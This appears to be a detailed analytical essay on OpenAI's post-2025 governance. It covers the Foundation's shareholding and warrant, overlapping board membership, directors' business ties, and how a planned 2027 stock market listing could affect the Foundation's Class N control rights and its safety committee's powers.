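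Not For Private Gain raises the concern that the warrant encourages the Foundation to favor speed where caution might be better for the public, and that this could bias the SSC's decisions about releasing models. Selling the shares but keeping the warrant would make that problem worse in one respect. The Foundation would still gain from an enormous rise in the share price, but it would have no shares to lose money on if a reckless release went wrong. To be financially neutral about OpenAI Group's success, it would have to dispose of the warrant too.

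Without an economic stake, the Foundation would have less reason to care whether the company was well run, and investors could complain that it was making decisions with their money and none of its own. It would probably also fall below the 2% of shares it needs to sue OpenAI Group's directors over their balancing duty. It would still hold Class N stock, so it could ask to inspect the company's records.

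Mowshowitz sees a larger danger because he thinks a nonprofit that surrenders its financial rights tends to lose control later as well. He thought the control rights in the October 2025 agreements were about as good as one could hope for, but argued that control that does not match ownership is under constant pressure from people who want to take it away. OpenAI's history gives this prediction some support. If the Foundation sold its ordinary shares, it would have only the warrant and the Class N stock left to sell, and investors might pay a great deal for the Class N stock.

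A partial sale would avoid some of these problems. If the Foundation sold half its shares, it would have a large sum in cash and less to lose from delaying a model. It would also keep well over the 2% it needs to sue. But it would still have a large financial interest in OpenAI Group's success.

### A 5% stake for the US government

In July 2026 OpenAI was discussing a plan to give the US government 5% of the company before a stock market listing, according to The American Bazaar's *OpenAI discusses 5% government stake ahead of planned IPO* (2026). The stated aim was to spread the benefits of AI's growth more widely. OpenAI proposed that several AI companies do the same.

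Not For Private Gain reported that by September OpenAI had not said whether its 5% would be new shares or come from existing holders. The choice would matter a lot to the Foundation. At the March valuation, 5% of OpenAI Group is worth about $43 billion.

If the company issued new shares and the government paid nothing for them, every holder would give up a twentieth of its stake. The Foundation would fall from about 22.3% to 21.2% and lose about $9.5 billion. If the Foundation supplied all the shares, it would fall to 17.3% and lose the full $43 billion, while the other investors would lose nothing. Not For Private Gain objected that having the Foundation supply the shares would give OpenAI Group an advantage over competitors whose investors had to bear the cost.

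Neither version would let the government appoint a director, because the Foundation would keep its Class N stock, but the government might be able to vote on removing one. The Foundation would have to approve any new shares that gave the government a vote on directors. Its veto covers only newly issued voting stock, however, so it would not apply if another investor transferred existing voting shares to the government.

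Not For Private Gain wants OpenAI to confirm that none of the shares for the federal government will come from the Foundation. The Foundation holds its shares as charitable assets, so its board could not give them up merely to spare the other investors. The directors would have to explain why giving $43 billion to the government would serve the mission better than spending it on the Foundation's own programs, and the attorneys general could challenge their explanation in court.

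## October 2025 to December 2026: two boards with mostly the same members

The Foundation's board decides whether to sell shares, approve new voting stock or replace OpenAI Group's directors. Nearly all of its members also sit on OpenAI Group's board, so they oversee a company they help run.

### Who has sat on the boards

When the recapitalization closed in October 2025, the Foundation had nine directors: Sam Altman and the eight independent directors listed in *The End of OpenAI's Nonprofit Era*. Bret Taylor chaired the board. The other independent directors were Adam D'Angelo, Larry Summers, Zico Kolter, former Gates Foundation head Sue Desmond-Hellmann, retired US Army general Paul Nakasone, infrastructure investor Adebayo Ogunlesi and former Sony executive Nicole Seligman. Every director except Kolter also joined OpenAI Group's board.

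Summers resigned in November 2025, soon after Congress released his emails with the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein. David Vélez and Robin Vince joined both boards in July 2026, and Paul Christiano joined only the Foundation's board in September.

| Date | Foundation directors | OpenAI Group directors | Foundation directors who are not on OpenAI Group's board |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 October 2025 | 9 | 8 | 1 (Kolter) |
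| After Summers resigned, November 2025 | 8 | 7 | 1 (Kolter) |
| 21 July 2026 | 10 | 9 | 1 (Kolter) |
| 9 September 2026 | 11 | 9 | 2 (Kolter and Christiano) |

The Foundation has appointed only its own directors to OpenAI Group's board. There is no public record of it removing any of them.

### The deadline of October 2026

Both state agreements gave OpenAI a year from the recapitalization to have a second director, in addition to Kolter, sit only on the Foundation's board. Christiano was appointed on 9 September, seven weeks before the deadline, but the two states had worded the requirement differently.

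According to the Delaware Department of Justice, the Foundation needed at least two directors, including the SSC's chair, who do not serve on OpenAI Group's board. Kolter and Christiano meet this requirement.

Paragraph 14 of the agreement with the California Attorney General requires "at least one current NFP director", in addition to the SSC's chair, to serve only on the nonprofit's board. If "current" means in office when the parties signed the agreement, one of the directors on both boards had to leave OpenAI Group's board and stay at the Foundation, but none did. If it means in office at the deadline, Christiano meets the requirement.

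The stricter reading fits the wording better. Anyone serving on a board is a current director, so the word "current" would add nothing on the looser reading. Elsewhere, the agreement uses "currently" to describe the position when it was signed. OpenAI also seems to have expected an existing director to move, because it promised on its structure page that a second Foundation director would "transition" to serving only on the Foundation's board.

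But the looser reading serves the requirement's purpose at least as well. A director who left the company's board to serve only on the Foundation's would have had to oversee decisions he or she had helped to make, while Christiano had made none of them. If a director had done so in place of Christiano's appointment, eight of ten Foundation directors would have sat on both boards, almost the same share as the current nine of 11. Even the *OpenAI Report Card*, which is critical of OpenAI, accepts that the appointment met the requirement, though it says OpenAI satisfied the minimum "but not the intent".

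They also suggest that the appointment was a public relations move after the Hugging Face break-in. The deadline would have required a second such director by late October anyway, so the timing alone proves little. The choice of Christiano is better evidence of the board's motives, because a board that wanted only to meet the deadline could have found somebody less critical. Christiano led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 and later founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that studies how to keep advanced AI in line with human interests. According to InternetUA, Christiano wrote on joining the board that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level.

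Christiano also advises the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body that evaluates AI models. The OpenAI Foundation announced that he would withdraw from all OpenAI matters and all model evaluations in that role.

### The first mission report

Paragraph 17 of the California agreement requires OpenAI Group to publish, at least once a year, a report demonstrating progress toward its mission. Delaware law does not require this of ordinary PBCs. No report had appeared by early September 2026, and it is unclear whether the company published one by the anniversary in late October. The agreement sets no date for the first report, so OpenAI could argue that a report on its first year is not due until that year has ended.

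Nine people have duties to both the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group. Not For Private Gain asked OpenAI to describe occasions when those duties conflicted and what the directors decided. It also asked whether the Foundation's board has its own lawyers.

Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026) assesses the company against its charter under five headings and ends with a commentary by the Long-Term Benefit Trust, the body that guards Anthropic's mission. The Foundation could write a similar commentary for OpenAI Group's report. But unless Kolter and Christiano wrote it, OpenAI Group's directors would be commenting on their own work.

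### Directors who would have to judge themselves

The same difficulty affects the power to remove directors. Suppose OpenAI Group's nine directors unanimously approve a lobbying campaign, and Kolter and Christiano conclude that it harms the mission. At a full meeting of the Foundation's board, the two would need four more votes to remove anyone, and all four would have to come from people who had voted for the campaign. To remove all nine directors, at least four would have to vote for their own removal.

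Asking the nine to step aside would not solve the problem. Under Delaware's default rules, the other two directors, Kolter and Christiano, are too few of the 11 to hold a meeting. If the nine attended but abstained, two votes would not be a majority of those present. The board could probably delegate the decision to a committee of Kolter and Christiano, which Delaware generally allows, but the nine would have enough votes to block that.

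Not For Private Gain argued that even conscientious directors would struggle to keep their two roles separate. It said that if they ended up loyal mainly to the company, the Foundation's power to hire and fire directors would be "effectively meaningless".

Directors who sit on both boards face the least conflict between their legal duties on safety and security, where the mission comes first at both organizations. They therefore cannot defend a riskier decision by saying they owed it to OpenAI Group's investors. On lobbying, pricing or a large contract, OpenAI Group's directors must also weigh profit, so the same person could properly support a decision there and have reason to oppose it at the Foundation.

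Matching duties do not make directors good judges of their own conduct. Nine of the Foundation's 11 directors now also sit on OpenAI Group's board. If the Foundation's board asked whether OpenAI Group's directors should have known about the warnings before the Hugging Face break-in, those nine would be judging themselves or the board they sit on. Seven of them were directors when the break-in happened, and the other two, Vélez and Vince, joined afterward.

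### The directors' business interests

Several directors also have business interests that may affect their judgment. Not For Private Gain counted six with commercial ties to OpenAI or its market, all of whom sit on both boards:

- Altman has investments in OpenAI partners and suppliers, including the fusion company Helion Energy.
- Taylor runs Sierra, which builds chatbots with OpenAI's models.
- D'Angelo runs Quora, whose Poe platform is a large OpenAI customer.
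- Ogunlesi's firm is a partner in a $30 billion fund for AI data centers.
- Vélez and Vince run Nubank and BNY, which both buy OpenAI's products.

Some of these ties are more serious than others. BNY is a very large bank, and buying software from OpenAI gives Vince little obvious reason to favor OpenAI's investors over its mission. But a director who owns part of a supplier can profit directly from OpenAI's spending. According to the *OpenAI Report Card*, OpenAI signed a $20 billion contract with the chipmaker Cerebras about two months after the California agreement, while Altman and D'Angelo held shares in it. The *Report Card* also puts Altman's stakes in about nine companies that do business with OpenAI at more than $2 billion in total. A US House committee has opened an investigation.

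None of this proves that a director put private interests first. OpenAI's conflict of interest policy might require directors to stay out of such votes, but OpenAI has not published it. But a Foundation board with different members could investigate a suspicious contract without investigating its own directors.

### Protection from investors

A second objection is that the Foundation's power may protect directors from investors more than it protects the mission. Not For Private Gain argued that if most of the Foundation's directors were loyal to the company, the power would mainly strengthen them against large shareholders such as Microsoft. The press first reported the idea of special voting rights in February 2025 as a defense against Elon Musk's takeover bid, which gives this argument some support.

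In an ordinary company, stockholders can vote out directors who perform badly. OpenAI Group's investors can remove only three of the nine directors in a year, and have no vote on the Foundation's board. OpenAI has announced no change to the Foundation's governance since the recapitalization. If the Foundation's directors still choose one another, as they did under the 2016 bylaws, they can keep each other in office at both organizations unless an attorney general goes to court.

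However, a board that must sometimes put a mission ahead of profit needs protection from investors, who could otherwise dismiss directors for delaying a profitable model. The Class N stock protects directors who care mainly about keeping their positions as much as it protects those who care about the mission. The objection therefore depends on whether anything else holds the directors to the mission.

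### OpenAI's reply and the safeguards

OpenAI says on its structure page that having the same directors on both boards avoids "fragmented governance" and helps the mission and commercial success advance together. It does not develop the argument there, but there is a reasonable case for it.

Directors who sit on both boards receive the company's papers and hear its managers' explanations. A Foundation board made up entirely of outsiders would know much less and might have to rely on what those managers chose to tell it. Two separate boards could also spend months in conflict, with one replacing the other's directors while the company faced an urgent decision. Parent companies often put their own directors on a subsidiary's board for similar reasons, since this helps the parent get its decisions carried out.

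Whether the overlap helps the Foundation in the same way depends on which role the directors put first. A wholly owned subsidiary has no outside investors to satisfy, but OpenAI Group's directors have duties to investors who owned about 74% of the company at closing, and running the business probably takes much more of their attention than overseeing it does. The information argument also supports a smaller overlap, since three or four shared directors could keep the Foundation informed. If four of the nine left OpenAI Group's board and stayed at the Foundation, six of the Foundation's 11 directors would not sit on the board they were judging.

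Paragraph 21 of the California agreement requires directors who sit on both boards to take annual training on their duties to each. OpenAI Group's chief compliance officer and outside lawyers provide the training. It can help a director recognize a conflict, but it doesn't provide someone without a conflict to make the decision, and the chief compliance officer works for the company that the Foundation oversees.

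The rule that most of OpenAI Group's directors must be independent mainly concerns independence from the company's managers, so an independent director can still sit on both boards. If only employment counts, eight of the nine directors are independent. If any commercial tie listed in Not For Private Gain disqualified a director, only Desmond-Hellmann, Nakasone and Seligman would qualify, and the rule requires five. The company's board decides who qualifies, and Not For Private Gain rates OpenAI as "potentially noncompliant" with the rule.

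The attorneys general are an outside check. Under paragraph 18, members of the Foundation board's Mission & Strategy Committee must be available to meet the California Attorney General's office twice a year, and senior members of OpenAI Group four times a year. In those meetings, the office could ask whether the Foundation's board had considered replacing any of OpenAI Group's directors. The meetings are private, so the public does not know whether the office has asked this.

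Alnoor Ebrahim, a management professor at Tufts University, told Fortune (2026) that it would be hard to hold either board legally accountable for safety because neither organization's mission explicitly mentions it. That is a fair criticism of the mission statements, but the state agreements do mention safety and contain specific promises that the attorneys general can enforce.

### A power in reserve or an idle one?

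In testimony in May 2026, Taylor, the chair, described the Foundation as a "grantmaking organization", which suggests that oversight is not the first thing he associates with it.

But Taylor had been asked about research staff. He did not deny that the Foundation could dismiss directors or stop a release, and Kolter testified in the same trial that the SSC had delayed models. When Christiano joined in September, Taylor said the appointment would strengthen "the Board's oversight". Taylor's testimony is therefore weak evidence that the Foundation neglects its powers, but better evidence of what it emphasizes, because he chairs both boards and would normally lead any discussion of replacing a director. The testimony also matches the Foundation's hiring, which had concentrated on grants and general operations.

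The lack of removals is weak evidence too. Companies seldom remove directors in their first year, and directors who lose the board's confidence often resign before a vote. The power to remove directors can also influence them even if no one uses it.

If the Foundation is holding the power in reserve, its records should show that its board meets separately from OpenAI Group's, with its own agenda and lawyers, and regularly reviews how well the company's directors have served the mission. They should also show that the board considered removing directors after the Hugging Face break-in. A reasoned decision to keep all of them would be good evidence that the Foundation was prepared to use the power, especially if Kolter and Christiano had led the review. If the board never discussed removing anyone, it was probably neglecting the power.

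The evidence would be stronger if the Foundation had objected to something outside the SSC's authority, such as a lobbying campaign or a contract with a director's company, and OpenAI Group's board had backed down. The SSC's delays come close, but the committee can stop a release on its own authority, so the delays do not show that OpenAI Group's directors fear losing their seats.

OpenAI could publish much of this evidence without revealing commercial secrets. It could disclose how often the Foundation's board meets alone, who advises it, whether it reviews OpenAI Group's directors each year, and which directors must leave the room during those reviews.

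## 2026: what a stock market listing would do to the Foundation's control

OpenAI announced on 8 June 2026 that it had confidentially submitted a draft S-1 registration statement. According to Axios' *OpenAI files paperwork for an IPO* (2026), OpenAI had not decided when to hold its initial public offering (IPO) and thought some of its plans would be easier to carry out while it was private.

In August Sarah Friar, the finance chief, told employees that OpenAI "will be a public company in 2027", if not sooner, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI CFO Tells Employees Public Debut Coming by 2027* (2026). By early December OpenAI was aiming to list in the first half of 2027, according to a Financial Times report summarized in Radar Digital's *OpenAI struggles to raise US$ 20 billion and postpones IPO* (2026). It was still trying to complete a private funding round. In September it had sought $30 billion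 at a valuation of at least $1.4 trillion, but investors showed less interest than it expected, so it cut the target to $20 billion at $1.25 trillion.

OpenAI has not yet published a prospectus, so there is no official account of what a listing would do to the Class N stock. Staff at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, review a confidential draft, which a company normally has to publish at least 15 days before it starts marketing the shares.

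Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief of global affairs, gave the clearest public assurance in May 2026, when he told WIRED that the company would keep its structure after the IPO (*OpenAI Confidentially Files for IPO on the Heels of SpaceX and Anthropic*, 2026). His reason was that a PBC overseen by a nonprofit can consider its effects on society without putting shareholder value above everything else. But OpenAI could keep that general structure while weakening the Class N stock. In September, Not For Private Gain therefore asked OpenAI to confirm that the Foundation's Class N powers and the contractual rights of its Safety and Security Committee (SSC) would survive an IPO.

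The second request is sensible because start-up investors' contractual rights, such as access to company information, often end automatically at an IPO. If OpenAI's unpublished contract with the SSC has a similar clause, the committee could lose its right of approval on the day of the listing. That would be hard to reconcile with OpenAI's promises to the California Attorney General (2025), which set no end date for that right. OpenAI cannot end its agreement with the Attorney General without the state's written consent.

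### Which steps need the Foundation's approval

A start-up's investors usually hold preferred shares. These normally convert to common shares when the company lists, because public investors want simpler stock.

Suppose an investor paid $10 each for 20 preferred shares in Millbrook Ferries. Before the listing, the first $200 from any sale of the company goes to that investor. At the listing, the 20 shares become Class A common shares, and the investor loses that priority. The conversion usually has little effect on votes, because preferred shares tend to carry as many votes as the common shares they can convert into.

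The company also adopts a new certificate of incorporation. Some changes remove terms it no longer needs, such as the preferred stock's privileges. Others protect the board from outsiders, since anyone can now buy shares.

| Step | Does the Foundation have to approve it? |
|---|---|
| Converting preferred shares to common | Arguably yes, if the new shares vote on directors |
| Selling new shares that vote on directors | Yes |
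| Selling new shares that do not vote on directors | Probably not |
| Deleting the preferred stock's privileges | No, if the Class N stock keeps its rights |
| Giving directors staggered terms | Probably yes, if this limits the Foundation's power to remove them |
| Changing the mission or the Corporate Governance Guidelines | Yes |

The Foundation can therefore block an ordinary IPO, in which the public buys voting shares. The exception for Class B stock would not apply, because an IPO is not an acquisition. But OpenAI Group could offer non-voting shares, as Snap did in 2017.

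It is less clear whether the Foundation could veto the conversion of preferred shares into common shares. Its veto covers issuing "any share" that votes on directors, which would literally include the new common shares. The company could reply that the Foundation approved the conversion terms when it accepted the certificate in October 2025. The Foundation could settle the question by approving the conversion and the public sale together.

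Of the routine changes, staggered terms could weaken the Foundation's control the most. If the new certificate divides OpenAI Group's nine directors into three groups, with one group's terms ending each year, Delaware's default rule would let stockholders remove a director early only for cause. The Foundation, which can now replace all nine in a day, would then need two annual meetings to replace a majority.

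OpenAI Group might argue that staggered terms do not need the Foundation's approval because they affect every stockholder. The Foundation would have the better argument, because nobody else can replace the whole board at once. A new certificate could avoid the dispute by exempting the directors the Foundation appoints.

Such a change would probably also require 21 days' notice to the attorneys general, since it would materially reduce the Class N rights. An IPO that did not change those rights or the mission would not require this notice.

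### Would OpenAI Group be a "controlled company"?

The New York Stock Exchange (NYSE) and Nasdaq have looser governance rules for a "controlled company", in which one person, group or company has more than 50% of the votes for directors. OpenAI Group would qualify even if the Foundation sold all its ordinary shares, because the Foundation is guaranteed a majority of those votes.

Listed companies normally need a majority of independent directors, and independent directors must oversee executives' pay and the choice of board candidates. A controlled company can skip these requirements if it discloses that it is doing so, but it still needs an independent audit committee to oversee its accounts.

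OpenAI has already given up most of this freedom. Besides the independent majority, it promised the California Attorney General that only independent directors would sit on OpenAI Group's audit, compensation and nominating committees. These promises would still bind it after a listing.

The exemption could still affect who counts as independent. Under the California agreement, OpenAI Group's board decides which directors are independent. The stock exchanges also rely on the board's decision, but they automatically disqualify directors with certain business ties.

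Bret Taylor, OpenAI's chairman, also runs Sierra, which uses OpenAI's models. Under NYSE rules, a director who is an executive of a customer is not independent if the customer's payments to the listed company in any of the last three years exceeded $1 million or 2% of the customer's revenue, whichever is greater. If Sierra had annual revenue of $200 million and paid OpenAI $5 million that year, the payments would exceed the $4 million limit and Taylor would not qualify as independent.

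Nasdaq's limit is 5% of the *recipient's* revenue, or $200,000 if that is more. OpenAI estimates its 2026 revenue at $35 billion, according to Radar Digital, so the limit would be $1.75 billion and Taylor could qualify as independent. If OpenAI Group used the controlled-company exemption, neither exchange's limit would apply to its independent majority, which would have to meet only the California test. That test has no numerical limit.

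Neither exchange automatically disqualifies a director for also sitting on the controlling stockholder's board, so the nine people on both boards could stay on both after a listing.

A different exchange rule would make it riskier for the Foundation to give up its Class N stock. Both exchanges generally forbid a listed company from reducing its public stockholders' voting rights, for example by issuing new stock with extra votes. They allow special shares that existed before the listing, so the Class N stock should be acceptable. But if the Foundation gave it up after the listing, OpenAI Group would find it very hard to replace.

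### What critics want from the SEC

EyesOnOpenAI, a coalition of more than 50 nonprofit, labor and philanthropic organizations, wrote to the SEC about the planned IPO. Aguilar and Bracy, who belong to the coalition, say it wants OpenAI to disclose every governance risk and what each could cost investors. They argue the SEC should pause the IPO or attach conditions until OpenAI does so.

They worry that the Foundation could sell its equity and still choose the board. They also object that the certificate does not define the "safety and security" decisions in which directors must ignore stockholders' financial interests.

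That second objection matters to investors. The state agreements treat everything the SSC's members decide in that role as a safety and security matter, which is circular. Fried and Reiter expect many AI projects to raise such issues, so the directors might often be free, or even obliged, to disregard profit. A prospectus that explained how OpenAI interprets "safety and security" would give investors a much better idea of what they were buying.

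The coalition's request for disclosure is reasonable and within the SEC's role. The SEC can delay an offering while a company improves its prospectus. But it does not judge whether a company's governance is good, so it could not make the Foundation give up its Class N stock just because investors might dislike that stock.

Ten state attorneys general asked the SEC in May to examine OpenAI's filings closely. Their main concern was the reported overlap between Sam Altman's investments and companies that do business with OpenAI. They also warned that state pension funds could be "forced buyers", because funds that hold a broad range of listed companies would probably have to own OpenAI, according to Bloomberg Law's *State Legal Leaders Seek SEC Probe of OpenAI's Public Offering* (2026).

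### The comparison with Ben & Jerry's

Fried and Reiter make a more fundamental objection. They argue that "guardians", their term for people who choose their own successors and can put a company's mission ahead of its investors, might use their power badly and harm both investors and the mission. This adds to critics' usual worry that guardians will give in to commercial pressure.

The main example is the dispute over Ben & Jerry's sales in Israel. The brand's independent directors and Unilever had previously settled their disagreements in private for about two decades. After the directors announced their decision on those sales in 2021, several US states sold their Unilever securities, and the two sides went to court. During the dispute, Unilever's chief executive resigned and the company lost billions of dollars in market value, more than Ben & Jerry's itself was worth.

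The directors also did not achieve their own aim, since the ice cream stayed on sale in Israel. In 2025 Unilever spun off its ice cream businesses into a separate company.

The loss of market value is the weakest part of this example. Unilever's unpopular bid for GSK's consumer health business in January 2022 also sent its shares down sharply. The dispute over Israel was clearly expensive, but it was not Unilever's only problem.

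Fried and Reiter's second example is the nonprofit board's dismissal of Altman in 2023. When a senior executive objected that the directors could not have a duty to let the company die, one director replied that its destruction "could be consistent with the board's mission". The dismissal nearly ruined the investors and also backfired on safety, because most of the directors and some of the most safety-minded researchers eventually left. Fried and Reiter acknowledge that the directors may have had reasons unrelated to safety.

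The differences between OpenAI's present arrangement and Ben & Jerry's support both sides of the argument. Unilever could work around Ben & Jerry's directors, but OpenAI Group's investors cannot work around theirs, so a mistaken decision at OpenAI could hurt investors more and be harder for them to reverse. Employees could still undermine a decision by leaving, as they threatened to do in 2023.

The Foundation also has far more to lose, because its grants depend on the value of its stake. Fried and Reiter accept that this might make its directors less willing to sacrifice profit, at least until the Foundation sold its shares.

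Hershey and the drugmaker Novo Nordisk are listed companies controlled by bodies with a charitable purpose, and some investors might find them more encouraging examples. A trust that supports a school has about 80% of Hershey's votes, and a foundation appoints most of Novo Nordisk's directors. But Fried and Reiter note that both bodies depend on the companies' profits to pay for their work. The OpenAI Foundation also funds grants from its stake, but its mission could require it to stop a profitable product. Hershey's trust would have no comparable reason to do that.

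Fried and Reiter do not expect another crisis at OpenAI soon, because the directors have changed and stopping a model does less good when competitors can release similar ones. They think the danger will grow in the long run, because nobody can predict who will control the Foundation in twenty years. Their concern is reasonable, but two examples are too few to estimate how likely such a crisis is.

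### Can investors price the risk?

The best answer to these objections is that nobody has to buy OpenAI shares at full price. Suppose a Millbrook share would be worth $100 if the directors cared only about profit. An investor thinks there is a one in ten chance that the charity will someday make a decision that halves its value. The share is then worth $95 to that investor:

(90% × $100) + (10% × $50) = $95

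If other investors agree, Millbrook receives $5 less for each new share it sells. The existing owners bear that cost, including the charity, whose power causes it. New investors get a fair deal if they understand the terms and estimate the risk correctly.

Investors already accept similar limits at companies run by their founders. *Investor Brief* (2026), from the shareholder advocacy group Open MIC, describes how Elon Musk's special shares would make him the only person able to remove him as SpaceX's chief executive. SpaceX's prospectus reportedly warned investors that this "will limit or preclude your ability to influence corporate matters". Palantir, a data analysis company, listed in 2020 with founders' shares whose voting power adjusts to give the founders just under half of the votes, provided they hold enough stock. The Foundation's guaranteed majority at OpenAI works similarly.

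Open MIC opposes these arrangements and argues that AI is too important for founders to control without accountability. The Foundation is more accountable than a founder in one respect, because the attorneys general can enforce its duty to the public. OpenAI Group's other stockholders can also remove up to three of the nine directors in a year.

Founders usually have most of their wealth in their company, so investors can expect them to care about the share price. The Foundation's directors do not personally own its stake, and its mission may require them to accept a loss. The Foundation could also keep its Class N stock indefinitely, whereas a founder eventually dies or sells.

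Anthropic's listing on Nasdaq on 19 November 2026 is the closest recent test. Investors bought its shares even though a separate trust appoints directors to protect its mission. But according to Fried and Reiter's account from May, a large enough majority of Anthropic's stockholders can end that arrangement. OpenAI therefore cannot learn from Anthropic's IPO how much less investors would pay for shares without that power.

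The pricing argument has two further weaknesses. Investors cannot accurately price the SSC's powers while the contract that defines them is secret. Pension funds that track an index benefit when other investors demand a discount, but they have little choice about buying, even if they object to the company's governance. Both problems strengthen the case for a detailed prospectus, but neither is a good reason to ban the arrangement.

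### What would change even if the Foundation kept every right

A listing would make it much easier for stockholders to sue OpenAI Group's directors for failing to balance profit, the mission and other people's interests. While the company is private, the people suing must own at least 2% of its shares, worth $25 billion at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. Section 367 of Delaware's General Corporation Law lowers the threshold for a listed public benefit corporation to $2 million of stock if that is less than 2%.

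Such lawsuits would still be hard to win, but even a weak one takes time and money. The lower threshold would also help stockholders who thought the directors were neglecting the mission, including the Foundation if it had sold most of its shares.

Stockholders could also sue over misleading statements, for example if OpenAI Group told investors that a model was on schedule after the SSC had asked for a delay, and the share price fell when the delay became public. The SSC could still stop the model's release, but OpenAI Group would need to decide quickly what to disclose, and its managers might press the committee for an early answer.

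A listing would also make the financial effect of a delay more visible. A private company's valuation changes mainly when it raises money, but a listed company's changes every trading day. Thousands of employees could see the same day how a decision by the SSC had affected their savings. This could be a serious source of pressure, since employees' threat to leave helped reverse Altman's dismissal in 2023. But employees who had already sold their shares might be freer to support a costly delay.

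A listing would give the Foundation a market in which to sell its shares, but with more limits than Aguilar and Bracy suggest when they say it could sell "at any time". Investors who own shares before an IPO usually agree not to sell for about six months afterward. After that, a controlling stockholder can sell only a limited amount every three months unless the company registers a larger sale. The Foundation also could not sell while its directors knew important nonpublic information, such as an unannounced delay to a model.

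A listing would strengthen the Foundation in one respect, because many small investors never vote. On Fried and Reiter's reading, removing a director requires two thirds of all the votes outside the Foundation, including those that nobody casts. If holders of a quarter of the outside votes did not vote, 89% of the rest would have to support the removal.

A listing would also make more information public. SEC rules require a company to disclose significant transactions with its directors and name the directors it considers independent. A company must also normally file its important contracts with a controlling stockholder, so OpenAI might have to publish the SSC's approval contract and the Support and Services Agreement. It could ask to withhold some commercial details.

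The greatest pressure on the Foundation could come before the listing. OpenAI needs money, and the investment banks selling its shares might advise that the shares would sell for more if the Class N stock expired after, say, ten years. The Foundation could refuse, since a time limit would clearly reduce its rights. It could also make its approval of the IPO conditional on, for example, staff to support the SSC or fewer people serving on both boards. But nine of the 11 directors who would negotiate for the Foundation also sit on OpenAI Group's board.
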